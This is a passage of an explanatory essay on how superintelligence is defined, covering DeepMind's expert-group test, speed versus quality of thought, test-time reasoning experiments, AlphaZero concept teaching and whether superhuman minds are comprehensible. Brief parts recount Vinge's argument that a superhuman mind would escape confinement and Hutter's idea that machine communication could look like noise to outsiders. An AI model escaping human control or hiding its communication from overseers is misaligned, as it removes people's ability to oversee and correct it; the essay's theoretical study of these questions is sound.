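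Genewein and colleagues mostly avoid the need for a unit of intelligence by comparing machines with stronger opponents. We can find out whether a machine beats one expert, a hundred experts or a whole research field without knowing how much intelligence any of them has. This produces a ranking that extends well beyond the best individual, although Good's argument needs more than a ranking.

### DeepMind's test

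Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum and don't try to draw a sharp line on it. They place AGI at roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI a clear step above that. They describe a contest to illustrate the size of the step.

An ASI is at least a system that reliably outperforms groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. These groups have the technology and "cultural artifacts" of 2010, such as its textbooks, and are about as large as an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The ASI should also be faster, by a factor of perhaps ten or more. It would therefore get about a year for a problem on which 20,000 people had spent 200,000 person-years.

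The machine also has to beat people at their best. If one brilliant individual would do better than a team, the machine has to beat that individual.

The comparison needs a fixed date such as 2010 because people become more capable as their tools and education improve, even if their brains stay the same, so the threshold for "better than humans" rises over time. Genewein and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which people may use any technology they can invent. They could then match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task, and no machine could count as superhuman. The fixed date and the ten-year limit exclude this case, since Genewein and colleagues consider such a group unable to build an ASI in that time. AI Futures similarly fixes the date of its comparison by imagining the machine dropped into the present day.

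If the threshold is fixed to the experts of a past date, it can't be tested in a direct contest. Someone has to estimate what the experts of 2010 would have achieved, and for a hard unsolved problem the estimate may be little better than a guess. The threshold also becomes lower over time relative to what living people can do. By 2040, a machine could beat the experts of 2010 and still do much worse than a research institute with good AI tools.

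Genewein and colleagues considered a definition without this weakness, which they call "human obsolescence". Under it, a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. If the people still improve the result, the system is not an ASI. The definition doesn't need a date, because the people may use whatever tools they have.

They rejected it for two reasons. It sets a higher bar, possibly much higher, if people can keep using AI to increase their own abilities. It also encourages the mistaken belief that people would have no role left, when they would still be needed to use the system for things they find worthwhile. The second reason is about how readers would interpret the name, so a different name might solve it. A more serious difficulty is that people can fail to help simply because they are too slow. No human can improve the decisions of a trading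 program that acts within a millisecond, even if the program is quite stupid. People's failure to contribute is good evidence that the machine is better only when they have had time to contribute.

The definition they kept is hard to apply to tasks that take a fixed amount of time. Thinking ten times as fast may cut the time needed for a mathematical proof to a tenth, but a medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, whoever designs it. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the report that experiments and hardware would slow down even fully automated AI research, so the factor of ten can hardly apply to every task. They also set no limit on the resources the machine may use. *Superintelligence Reading Group* notes a similar ambiguity in "human-level AI", which may mean a machine that does a job as well as a person at any price, or one that does it as well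 for the price of hiring a person. A system that used a country's entire electricity supply to solve one problem could pass DeepMind's test, but it would not change the world much.

### Hard cases

A machine that could only play Go and predict the shapes of proteins, both at a superhuman level, would meet none of the definitions that depend on a wide range of tasks, from Good's to that of Genewein and colleagues. Genewein and colleagues name AlphaGo and AlphaFold, DeepMind's programs for those two tasks, as systems that their definition rules out. The machine's place on Chalmers's ladder would depend on the measure used, but any measure that ranked it highly for those two skills alone would be a poor measure of general intelligence.

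Morris and colleagues have only two categories of breadth, narrow and general, so they would put this machine in the same category as a chess program. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to this and proposed five degrees of generality instead. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" category between the two, based partly on how many skills a system has at expert level. Such categories are useful, but which skills a system has matters more for the explosion argument than how many.

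Even in a single domain, "superhuman" can be ambiguous. Genewein and colleagues call AlphaGo superhuman, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that Morris and colleagues place it one level lower, among systems at the 99th percentile. AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in 2016, so it was the better player but didn't win every game.

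A machine that equals the best expert in every field but beats none of them is harder to classify. Good, Bostrom, and Yudkowsky and Soares all require a large lead, so it fails their definitions. It also falls short of Morris and colleagues' top level, which requires outperforming everyone. But it is AI+, because it is at least as good as any person in every field and better in at least one, unless that person is the best in the world in every field. It therefore scores higher on any overall measure that rises with each ability, without anyone having to decide how much each ability is worth.

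*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) would also count this machine as superhuman. Its definition, in terms of games, requires an AI to outperform a representative rational player in at least one game and do no worse in any other. Experts must also never judge the AI's strategy to be below average. AI Futures calls a machine that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks a "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" and places it below ASI. Genewein and colleagues say such a machine would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI.

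Such a machine may never exist, or may exist only briefly. In *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) notes that within about a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. MIRI infers that AI is unlikely to stay near the level of the best scientists for long. Go is only one skill, and progress elsewhere may be slower. But if a machine's abilities pass those of the best experts at different times, it will never exactly equal all of them at once.

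Suppose a machine is far better than every person at every intellectual activity, but large organisations still outperform it. It is ultraintelligent by Good's definition and superintelligent by Bostrom's 1998 definition. It also meets the definitions of Yudkowsky and Soares, though not their description of AI that is smarter than humanity collectively. If its lead is large enough, AI Futures would also call it an ASI, and Chalmers would call it AI++. Genewein and colleagues would not call it an ASI. But if its owner ran a million copies that cooperated well, the copies together might beat any organisation. Genewein and colleagues would count the copies as one system, which could then be an ASI even if the machine itself had not improved.

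The strongest models of late 2026 have solved problems that human experts had failed to solve. Genewein and colleagues list several examples. AI has proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. It has produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. It has translated the 500,000-line program Bun from one programming language to another in less than two weeks. It has also found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that let users gain privileges they shouldn't have.

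These models may have a large enough lead in their best subjects, but their abilities are still too uneven to meet any definition in the table that requires a lead at almost all tasks. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough even for AGI. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, January 2026) similarly observes that frontier models perform like experts on many difficult tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. Whether they have reached AGI is debatable, because whether they match the median person at "most" tasks depends on which tasks are on the list. On Chalmers's ladder, they would count as AI+ under a measure that gave enough weight to mathematics and programming, but might not even count as AI under one that depended on a system's weakest ability.

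AI models may already do as well as DeepMind's imaginary experts on some individual problems. Mathematicians have studied the Navier–Stokes equations for generations, but tens of thousands of them have never worked together for ten years on this one question, so nobody knows whether they would have answered it. The translation of Bun is easier to judge, because a large team of programmers could surely have done it in much less than ten years. The model's advantage there was mainly speed.

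## Speed, numbers and quality: three ways to exceed a human mind

A model that translates a large program in two weeks does something programmers could also do with more time. Whether this makes it more intelligent than they are, or just faster, matters for Good's argument, because speeding up or copying a program is much easier than making it cleverer. An intelligence explosion might need only better chips if a faster mind counts as more intelligent, or only more of the chips we have if a million copies do.

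### The fast dog and Bostrom's three forms

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge separated speed from quality while discussing whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asks readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who think a million times more slowly. After a few years, which would be a few minutes for the masters, the prisoner would surely have found a way out. Vinge calls a mind whose only advantage is speed *weakly superhuman*. *Strong superhumanity* is "more than cranking up the clock speed on a human-equivalent mind". Vinge imagines a dog's mind running very fast and asks: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, the dog would live those thousand years in less than nine hours, but presumably without gaining any human insight.

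The dog example is persuasive partly because dogs can't write anything down, whereas a person can record a result and start from it the next day. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky argues that the twenty-first century differs from the eleventh mainly because people had time to make discoveries that depended on earlier ones. The example shows that some minds gain little from extra time, but human minds evidently gain more.

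Bostrom's 2014 book divides superintelligence into three forms, which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* summarise:

- a *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster;
- a *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects, and is best at tasks that they can divide up and do at the same time;
- a *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people in practice can't do at all.

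The second form differs from Bostrom's 1998 definition, which excluded companies and the scientific community. The book allows a collective to qualify, but only if it vastly outperforms every existing collective.

The first way to exceed a human mind is speed. In *On the potential of superfast minds*, Milan (2024) quotes Bostrom's estimate that a human mind running 10,000 times faster could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed is equivalent to about four and a half years, which is enough time for a philosophy thesis. A thesis on the growth of oak trees would take longer, because the trees would still grow at their normal rate.

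### The speed explosion

Suppose that human engineers double the speed of computers every two years. Machines of human ability then take over the engineering, and each doubling still takes two years of *their* time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The machines then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. Yudkowsky set out this argument in 1996, in a passage that Chalmers quotes.

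| Doublings | Speed of the engineers | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times human | 2 years |
| 2 | 4 times | 3 years |
| 3 | 8 times | 3.5 years |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 3.996 years |
| 20 | about a million times | 4 years less two minutes |

The total always falls short of four years by the length of the last step. As the steps shrink, the total gets arbitrarily close to four years, and the speed exceeds every finite level before the four years are over. For the engineers, each doubling still takes two years, so they would live through an endless future within those four years.

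None of these engineers has to be cleverer than the first. Chalmers therefore treats the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, since either could happen without the other. If they happen together, with each generation twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, both speed and intelligence grow without limit within the same four years.

Physical limits would eventually stop the process, but perhaps not soon. Yudkowsky points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and argues that thought could run at least a million times faster on fairly ordinary hardware. That would be enough for all twenty doublings in the table.

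Manufacturing time is a more immediate problem. If each generation of chips also takes three months to manufacture, however fast its designers think, twenty doublings take nine years instead of four, and the speed never becomes infinite in a finite time. By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer expected faster chips to play much of a role, because an AI would do better to improve its algorithms or spread onto existing computers than to wait for new hardware.

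The same difficulty affects any science that depends on slow equipment. Yudkowsky remarks that astronomers who thought twice as fast would be twice as frustrated about telescope time. Mathematicians, by contrast, are limited almost entirely by thought. Most laboratories fall somewhere in between. They close at night so that the researchers can sleep, which suggests that the researchers, rather than the instruments, are slowing the work. But a project that needs five years of thinking and five years of experiments, one after the other, would still take five years if the thinking became a million times faster. Faster researchers would have a strong reason to build faster instruments, though they would have to use their existing equipment to do so.

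Chalmers credits the speed explosion to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, whose own version is more quantitative. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumes that the price of computing halves every four years when only human computer scientists work on it, and falls faster as machines join them. Each year's budget then buys more machines than the last, and these lower the price further. Solomonoff starts when 10,000 machines, enough to match the human computer scientists, cost 100 million dollars. If spending is ten million dollars a year, the capacity of the computer science community becomes infinite in about 11 years. Ten times the budget shortens this to less than five years, and a tenth of the budget lengthens it to more than 21.

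Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold. The model measures total computing capacity, which could come from faster machines, but Solomonoff describes ten thousand duplicates of one machine. Chalmers suggests calling growth by duplication a "population explosion".

### Faster than what?

In Yudkowsky's argument, the engineers speed up while the rest of the world keeps its usual pace. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers the other possibilities. In one example, minds live in a simulated world whose owner buys a computer a thousand times faster.

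If the owner speeds up the minds and their surroundings together, the minds notice nothing, because their clocks run faster too and a day's thinking still takes a day by those clocks. They could detect the change only by observing the outside world, which would seem to slow down.

If only the surroundings speed up, the effect is the same as if the minds had slowed down. More information reaches them for each thought, so they make better-informed but less considered decisions. Hutter compares this to having colleagues who answer promptly. If only the minds speed up, they can think longer about each observation but have fewer observations to think about. Their decisions improve relative to the world around them, though there may be a limit to how much anyone can work out from limited information.

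The owner could also use the extra computing power to add inhabitants. This would not make any individual more intelligent. The society as a whole might become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but Hutter sees no clear relation between how many people take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable. Inhabitants of the accelerating world wouldn't experience one, because their surroundings would speed up with them. Outsiders could record events and replay them in slow motion, with a growing delay, until their equipment could no longer keep up. After that, they might see only what looked like noise.

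This conclusion is too strong unless the simulated world is sealed. If everything in that world speeds up equally, only speed has exploded, so there is no intelligence explosion to miss. Outsiders could miss a real one if nothing came out of the simulation. But if the inhabitants sent out proofs and designs for medicines, people could check the proofs and test the medicines without understanding the reasoning behind them. Hutter grants that the inhabitants could send us information slowly enough for us to absorb, but he expects intelligent exchange to end after a brief period. Even then, we could count how many problems on a fixed list they solved each month.

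### Does speed count as intelligence?

Faster thinking alone doesn't move a machine up Chalmers's ladder, because Chalmers stipulates that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent. This seems right when two programs always give the same answers but one takes half the time. It is less convincing when there is a deadline. A chess program that searches until its time runs out will look further ahead on a faster computer and choose better moves, so someone who saw only the moves would say it had become better at chess.

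Chalmers also stipulates that we judge intelligence entirely by behaviour. The two stipulations are compatible only if we judge each mind by what it does in a given amount of its own time. That convention is reasonable, but most comparisons people care about, such as who first finds the flaw in a bank's software, depend on ordinary clock time.

The improvement from speed can also be modest. A chart from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, shows the ratings of chess programs rising in nearly a straight line for more than thirty years, while the computing power they used grew exponentially. Each doubling of computing power therefore raised ratings by roughly the same amount.

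### More time for language models

Researchers can directly test what extra time does for language models. Many of these models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and researchers can lengthen the chain without changing the model. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a crude method in which software stops the model from ending its reasoning and adds the word "Wait". Longer reasoning improved the answers, and the trend continued to some extent when the software did this two, four and six times.

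A model could instead use the same amount of computation to make many short attempts and choose the most common answer. *L1* (2025) compared the two methods using an equal number of tokens, the fragments of words that a model produces. One longer chain of reasoning was almost always better than a vote, although voting still improved results by more than 10% in some cases.

A maze shows why one long attempt can be much better than many short ones. Suppose it has 20 forks, and every wrong turning is a dead end after one step. Someone who can step back after each mistake gets through in at most 60 steps, while someone who must leave after the first mistake, and remembers nothing, gets through about once in a million attempts. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) similarly showed that a long chain of reasoning has an exponential advantage over short ones on some problems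 about whether two points in a network are connected. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found the same kind of gap on tasks with many successive steps. Voting among separate answers improved a model from Google's Gemma 3 family only slightly, but reasoning step by step with the same number of tokens improved it a great deal.

*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) seems to contradict this. It compared ten independent attempts with having the model revise its own answer 40 times. For the same number of tokens, the independent attempts raised the chance of getting at least one correct answer much more. But revising a finished answer is different from reasoning for longer before giving one. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), models that revise repeatedly tend to get stuck on answers they have already given. Vinge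 similarly predicted that an immortal person with a mind of fixed capacity "would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years.

These experiments used models that are now old, some of them small, so the effects may differ in size today. They are still good evidence that more time improves a mind's answers only if the mind can use the extra time to do something new.

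### A million copies

Voting helps only if the individual voters are good enough. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, and its copies make their mistakes independently. A majority of 11 copies is right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If the questions are misleading and each copy is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time. Real copies share many of their mistakes, so they gain less from voting than independent copies would.

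Numbers help much more when somebody can recognise a correct answer. A model that finds a valid proof once in a hundred attempts will almost certainly find at least one in 500 attempts, and a proof checker can reject the invalid ones. This is the most favourable case for replacing quality with quantity, but each attempt must still have some chance of success. A billion attempts would not help if that chance were zero, as it presumably is for dogs attempting algebra.

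Copies can also talk to each other, but this takes much more computation. In the designs that *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares, five models that debate for three rounds make roughly fifteen times as many calls as one model working alone. A fair comparison would therefore let the single model think fifteen times as long.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. Kasparov won in 62 moves over four months. Yudkowsky notes that the team played far better than its best members could have played alone. But most of the voters had little to add, and the strong players couldn't copy their skill into the weak ones, whereas machines could copy theirs. Kasparov also read the team's forum during the game, which makes his win weaker evidence against large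 groups.

Yudkowsky ranks quality above speed, and speed above quantity. One reason for ranking speed above quantity is that a fast worker can do the jobs of ten slow ones in turn, but ten slow workers can't always do the job of a fast one, because some steps have to wait for others. *Superintelligence 5* makes the same argument, except that it says a group often contains people with different knowledge and approaches, which one fast person would lack. A fast mind could try different approaches at different times, but only if it could think of them.

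The ranking also assumes that the members of a group communicate badly. Solomonoff thought that two experts sharing one head would achieve more than two sharing a room, because separate scientists have to put everything into words, while the parts of one large machine can share their knowledge in full detail. On this view, multiplying a machine's capacity by ten should multiply its scientific output by much more than ten. Good had compared linked machines with human committees in 1962, noting that committees have to use "the slow medium of speech". If the machines communicated closely enough, he wrote, it would be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

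If Good is right, there is no sharp line between a collective superintelligence and a quality superintelligence. A million copies of a mind that exchange one message a day are clearly separate minds. If they share every memory and half-formed idea, they may understand things that no single copy could, and it would be natural to call them one better mind.

### Can speed produce quality?

In principle, a slow and limited mind can produce any answer that a better one can. Yudkowsky imagines a person who can't understand linear algebra but never dies or gets bored. With an endless paper tape, this person could carry out by hand every step of a program that simulates the mathematician John von Neumann. The tape would eventually contain correct linear algebra, but the person still wouldn't understand it. Someone would first have to write the program, though, and patience alone isn't enough to do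 that.

Bostrom holds that the three forms of superintelligence have the same *indirect reach*, because each could eventually create the others. That can't be true of every fast mind, since speeding up a dog's mind would not enable it to design a better one, but it is more plausible for minds that can already do AI research. A thousand years of research by human-level engineers might well produce a design for a better mind, and at a million times human speed that research would take about nine hours, not counting experiments. So even if speed doesn't count as intelligence, machines that are only faster than people could still start the explosion Good described.

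## Intelligence beyond human comprehension

The definitions so far describe what a machine can do, but Hutter adds the requirement that its intelligence be beyond human comprehension. In a list of terms, Hutter renames Chalmers's AI++ "hyper-intelligent" and explains it as "incomprehensibly more intelligent than humans". Chalmers asked only for a gap like the one between a person and a mouse, and in a later reply to critics still defines superintelligence by the size of the gap alone.

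Hutter's definition also depends on who is trying to understand the machine, what tools they have and how long they spend. A machine could stop being hyper-intelligent if someone wrote a good textbook about it, even if the machine itself stayed the same.

### Does a large gap prevent understanding?

A mouse's inability to understand people is poor evidence that we couldn't understand a machine as far above us in intelligence as we are above mice. A mouse has no idea how any mind works, including minds exactly as intelligent as its own, so the gap in intelligence may not be the reason it can't understand ours.

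The economist Robin Hanson, who collected replies to Vinge in 1998, made a similar objection to Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish. Hanson thought that goldfish fail to understand us mainly because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People can use language, logic and a theory of computation to reason about minds quite unlike their own. If understanding depends on crossing a threshold of this kind, a mind just above it may be able to follow one far above it. Similarly, a slow reader can get through a book by someone much cleverer, though some books may still be too hard.

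Minds can also baffle us without being more intelligent than we are. For more than a thousand years nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs, although the scribes who wrote them were no cleverer than the scholars who failed to decipher them.

Hutter allows that people might be able to understand machines more intelligent than themselves. If intelligence has an upper limit and people are already close to it, then machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent "but not incomprehensibly so". People could record what the machines did, play it back slowly and follow it. Hutter doubts that people are that close but can't rule it out.

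"Incomprehensible" can also mean at least three things:

- we could not predict what the machine will do;
- we could not understand its reasoning, even after a patient explanation;
- we could not recognise it as intelligent.

### Predicting what it will do

Vinge wrote that science fiction authors had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their galactic empires millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future. Some writers define the singularity by this unpredictability.

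Chess gives a good reason to expect part of what Vinge describes. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains that anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, could play at least as well by making those moves. Deep Blue's programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have predicted all its moves without a computer.

People could still predict some of the program's moves. If a good amateur has a 90% chance of predicting each move, they will predict all the moves in a 40-move game only about 1.5% of the time. On average they will miss four, and those four may well decide the game.

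Yet the programmers could foresee the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how the stronger we believe a program to be, the surer we are that it will win and the less sure we are of its next move. It concludes that we can still reason about minds more intelligent than our own, because we can often predict the consequences of their actions better than the actions themselves.

Such a prediction requires knowing the machine's goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew that its goal was to win. If someone had secretly set it to lose, its skill would have made a loss just as certain. People who knew that a machine was superintelligent but didn't know its goal could predict only that it would probably achieve that goal.

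Chess also has a short list of legal moves. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. A machine that acts in the wider world isn't limited to a fixed set of moves, and its opponents may not even know what kinds of move are available.

In one of the replies that Hanson collected, Bostrom objected that Vinge's wall is a very strong claim, because it means that we can't know anything about the world after superintelligence, rather than just that we know little. If that were true, nobody would have a reason to try to steer events towards a good outcome, because they couldn't tell what effect it would have. Bostrom thought that if the builders gave the machine their values, those values would be a guide to the result, though we might still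 be unable to work out how the machine would achieve the result. For example, if it wanted as much pleasure in the universe as possible, we might have no idea what the universe would look like.

The physicist Michael Nielsen argued in another reply that we can make predictions without being certain, as long as we have grounds for thinking some futures more likely than others. Physics provides some of those grounds. For example, a superintelligence almost certainly can't send signals faster than light.

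Even simple creatures can correctly predict some of the behaviour of much more intelligent ones. The programmer Hal Finney observed that butterflies avoid large animals, including people, and are right to do so. Butterflies can predict only a tiny part of human behaviour, but that part includes most of what matters to them.

Vinge treated the wall as only partly opaque. In the same essay, he predicts that a superhuman mind would escape confinement, considers human extinction as one possible result, and says that people have some freedom to set the initial conditions. By 1998 he was claiming only that progress under superhuman minds would be qualitatively less understandable than past advances.

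This weaker claim is plausible, but unpredictable moves don't distinguish a hyper-intelligent machine from other things. We also can't predict the moves of any chess program that plays better than we do, or the roll of a pair of dice.

### Understanding its reasoning

People failed to foresee many of Deep Blue's moves, but they could study the games afterwards and see why the moves worked. A machine's reasoning would be incomprehensible in a more interesting sense if we could not understand it even when the machine explained it as well as it could.

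No amount of teaching will get a dog to understand algebra. The philosopher Colin McGinn named this condition *cognitive closure* in 1989. A mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't. McGinn saw no reason to assume that people can grasp everything. He argued that we are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness, although the explanation involves nothing supernatural and a different kind of mind might understand it.

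The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite view in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls people *universal explainers*, meaning that they can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Part of his argument comes from computing. Given enough time and memory, a very simple computer can carry out any calculation that an advanced one can, so computers above a low threshold differ only in speed and memory. Deutsch thinks that minds have a similar threshold, and that people have passed it while other animals have not. In his view, a superintelligence could think faster and remember more, but people could use their own machines to make up the difference.

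Damien Sullivan put the same idea more concretely in the replies to Vinge. A computer with 16 megabytes of memory can do more than one with 4 kilobytes, but the difference is not like the one between a computer and a wristwatch. Sullivan saw no evidence of minds that differ from ours the way a computer differs from a wristwatch.

Deutsch's argument is weakest where it moves from calculating to understanding. Yudkowsky's imaginary person with an endless paper tape could carry out every step of von Neumann's thinking and still not understand linear algebra. Deutsch therefore needs a further premise, that people can invent whatever concepts an explanation requires. Their record is impressive, since nothing in the lives of early humans called for quantum mechanics, but it doesn't prove that people can grasp every idea. McGinn's comparison with animals doesn't settle the question either, because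 people may have crossed a threshold that monkeys did not.

Even if Deutsch is right, an explanation could be too long for anyone to finish. Someone who reads 300 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through about 2.6 billion words in 50 years. An explanation of ten billion words that could not be shortened would take that reader 190 years.

A group could divide the reading. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that mathematicians already do this. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, rests on thousands of pages and decades of work, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Hanson similarly argued that individuals may be limited in the complexity they can handle, but that humanity as a whole is not.

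Hanson's claim holds only if the explanation can be split into parts that can each be stated briefly. For example, a 10,000-page proof might consist of 200 separate results, each with a one-page statement and a 50-page proof. A mathematician could then check one result in detail, trust colleagues with the others, and read the 200 pages of statements to see how the results fit together. But if every page depended on details from all the others, there would be no short statements to share, and each member of the group would understand only a fragment of the proof.

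People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so they handle larger structures by grouping many details under one concept. Writing the details down doesn't provide that concept. A mind that could consider ten thousand relations together might immediately see something that people could only verify line by line.

Deutsch's remedy is to extend our own speed and memory. Hutter doubts that this would help us for long, because a brain's capacity is limited even with a direct connection to a computer. Most of the growth would be in the artificial part, which would eventually make the biological part superfluous. If so, the being that finally understood the explanation would be hard to distinguish from the machines.

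A person with an ordinary brain and lifespan could not follow an explanation that takes a thousand years, so in practice it matters how far a machine could shorten its explanations. There is some reason for optimism, because teenagers now learn in weeks ideas that Newton needed years to work out. A superintelligence whose goals included teaching would presumably teach better than people do.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

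AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and it plays better than any person. Its methods are partly familiar to people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found many human chess concepts in its network, although it had never seen a human game.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers compared its network's activity along the continuation it preferred with the activity along worse ones. They searched for simple patterns that were stronger along the preferred continuation, or weaker if AlphaZero was avoiding something, and treated each as a candidate concept.

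Two filters removed more than 98% of the candidate concepts. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to a student, an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the finished program's moves in positions involving the concept. After training on some of these positions, the student had to do better on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only new concepts, meaning those that were easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human games. It removed 27.1% of the rest.

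Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each worked on three or four, and no two had the same set. They first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

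| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small. With eight rises, two falls and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual calculation gives at least 0.32. The gain is still probably not due to chance, but the evidence for it is weaker than it would be if the published standard error were right.

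The study also had no comparison group that practised on ordinary puzzles. The grandmasters may have learned only to expect strange answers, and so started looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level search for unusual ideas anyway.

One puzzle shows what the grandmasters had to learn. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on another square, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then moved it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance slightly weakened Black's king, so White could sacrifice the queen a few moves later and stand better. Without the pawn move, White would be losing. Almost nobody would predict this plan, but a chess player can follow it once AlphaZero has shown it.

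Following a plan is easier than grasping the concept behind it. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common, or why AlphaZero should treat them as one idea. The grandmaster who studied it improved from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, but may not have learned AlphaZero's concept.

The experiment suggests that the best human players can probably learn some concepts from a superhuman program that they didn't already know. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, went further and concluded that AlphaZero's knowledge is ultimately not beyond human grasp. The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because it tested only concepts that a weaker program had already learned. The 97.6% figure also doesn't measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge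 is beyond us, since many of the discarded patterns may have been familiar ideas or may have applied to only one position.

### Proofs that mathematicians have not digested

In mathematics, it is possible to know that an answer is right without understanding it. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines and the axioms. If the proof passes, the theorem is true, even if no one has read the proof. In 2026, AI systems produced such proofs of major results, including the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture.

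*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September 2026, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. It appeared a week after AI solved one of the subject's biggest open problems, according to *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026). The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object that a solution is only "a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding.

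Famous problems used to be a good proxy because people usually needed new ideas to solve them. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medallists complain that companies often rush to announce AI solutions without a proper write-up or any attempt to isolate the new methods.

This explains why people may not yet understand a proof, but it is not evidence that they can't. The medallists blame haste and a lack of willing mathematicians, not the limits of the human mind. Nguyen expects that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, as it already does for some human work. It would be much better evidence of closure if good mathematicians studied one of these proofs for decades and still could not explain why it worked, but the proofs are far too recent for that.

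Even a proof that nobody understood need not come from an incomprehensible mind. In 1976 two mathematicians proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Many of their colleagues found the proof unsatisfying because it gave so little insight. But the computer did only routine checking, and the calculation may have contained no further idea to understand.

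Mathematicians could also fall behind because machines produce too many proofs. If a team needs a year to understand one proof and machines produce a new one every day, the team will understand one proof in 365, even if it is well able to understand any of them. The medallists fear something like this when they warn of the mass production of true-or-false statements. People who want to know what their machines have discovered would be in much the same position as if the proofs were too difficult.

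### Recognising it as intelligent

Hutter uses an argument from data compression to suggest that a sufficiently advanced society of machines might not look intelligent. A message that repeats "AB" a thousand times can be replaced by a short instruction to repeat "AB" a thousand times. Any pattern left in a message can be used to shorten it further, so a fully compressed message has no patterns and looks like random noise. Machines would have good reasons to compress their information, since compression saves memory and brings out regularities. As they got better at it, their society might look more and more like noise to outsiders.

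A fully compressed message looks random only to someone who doesn't know how to decompress it. Encrypted internet traffic already looks random to an eavesdropper, who doesn't conclude that the people at each end are unintelligent. Machines would also have a reason to leave some repetition in their messages, because without it the receiver has no pattern to check for errors.

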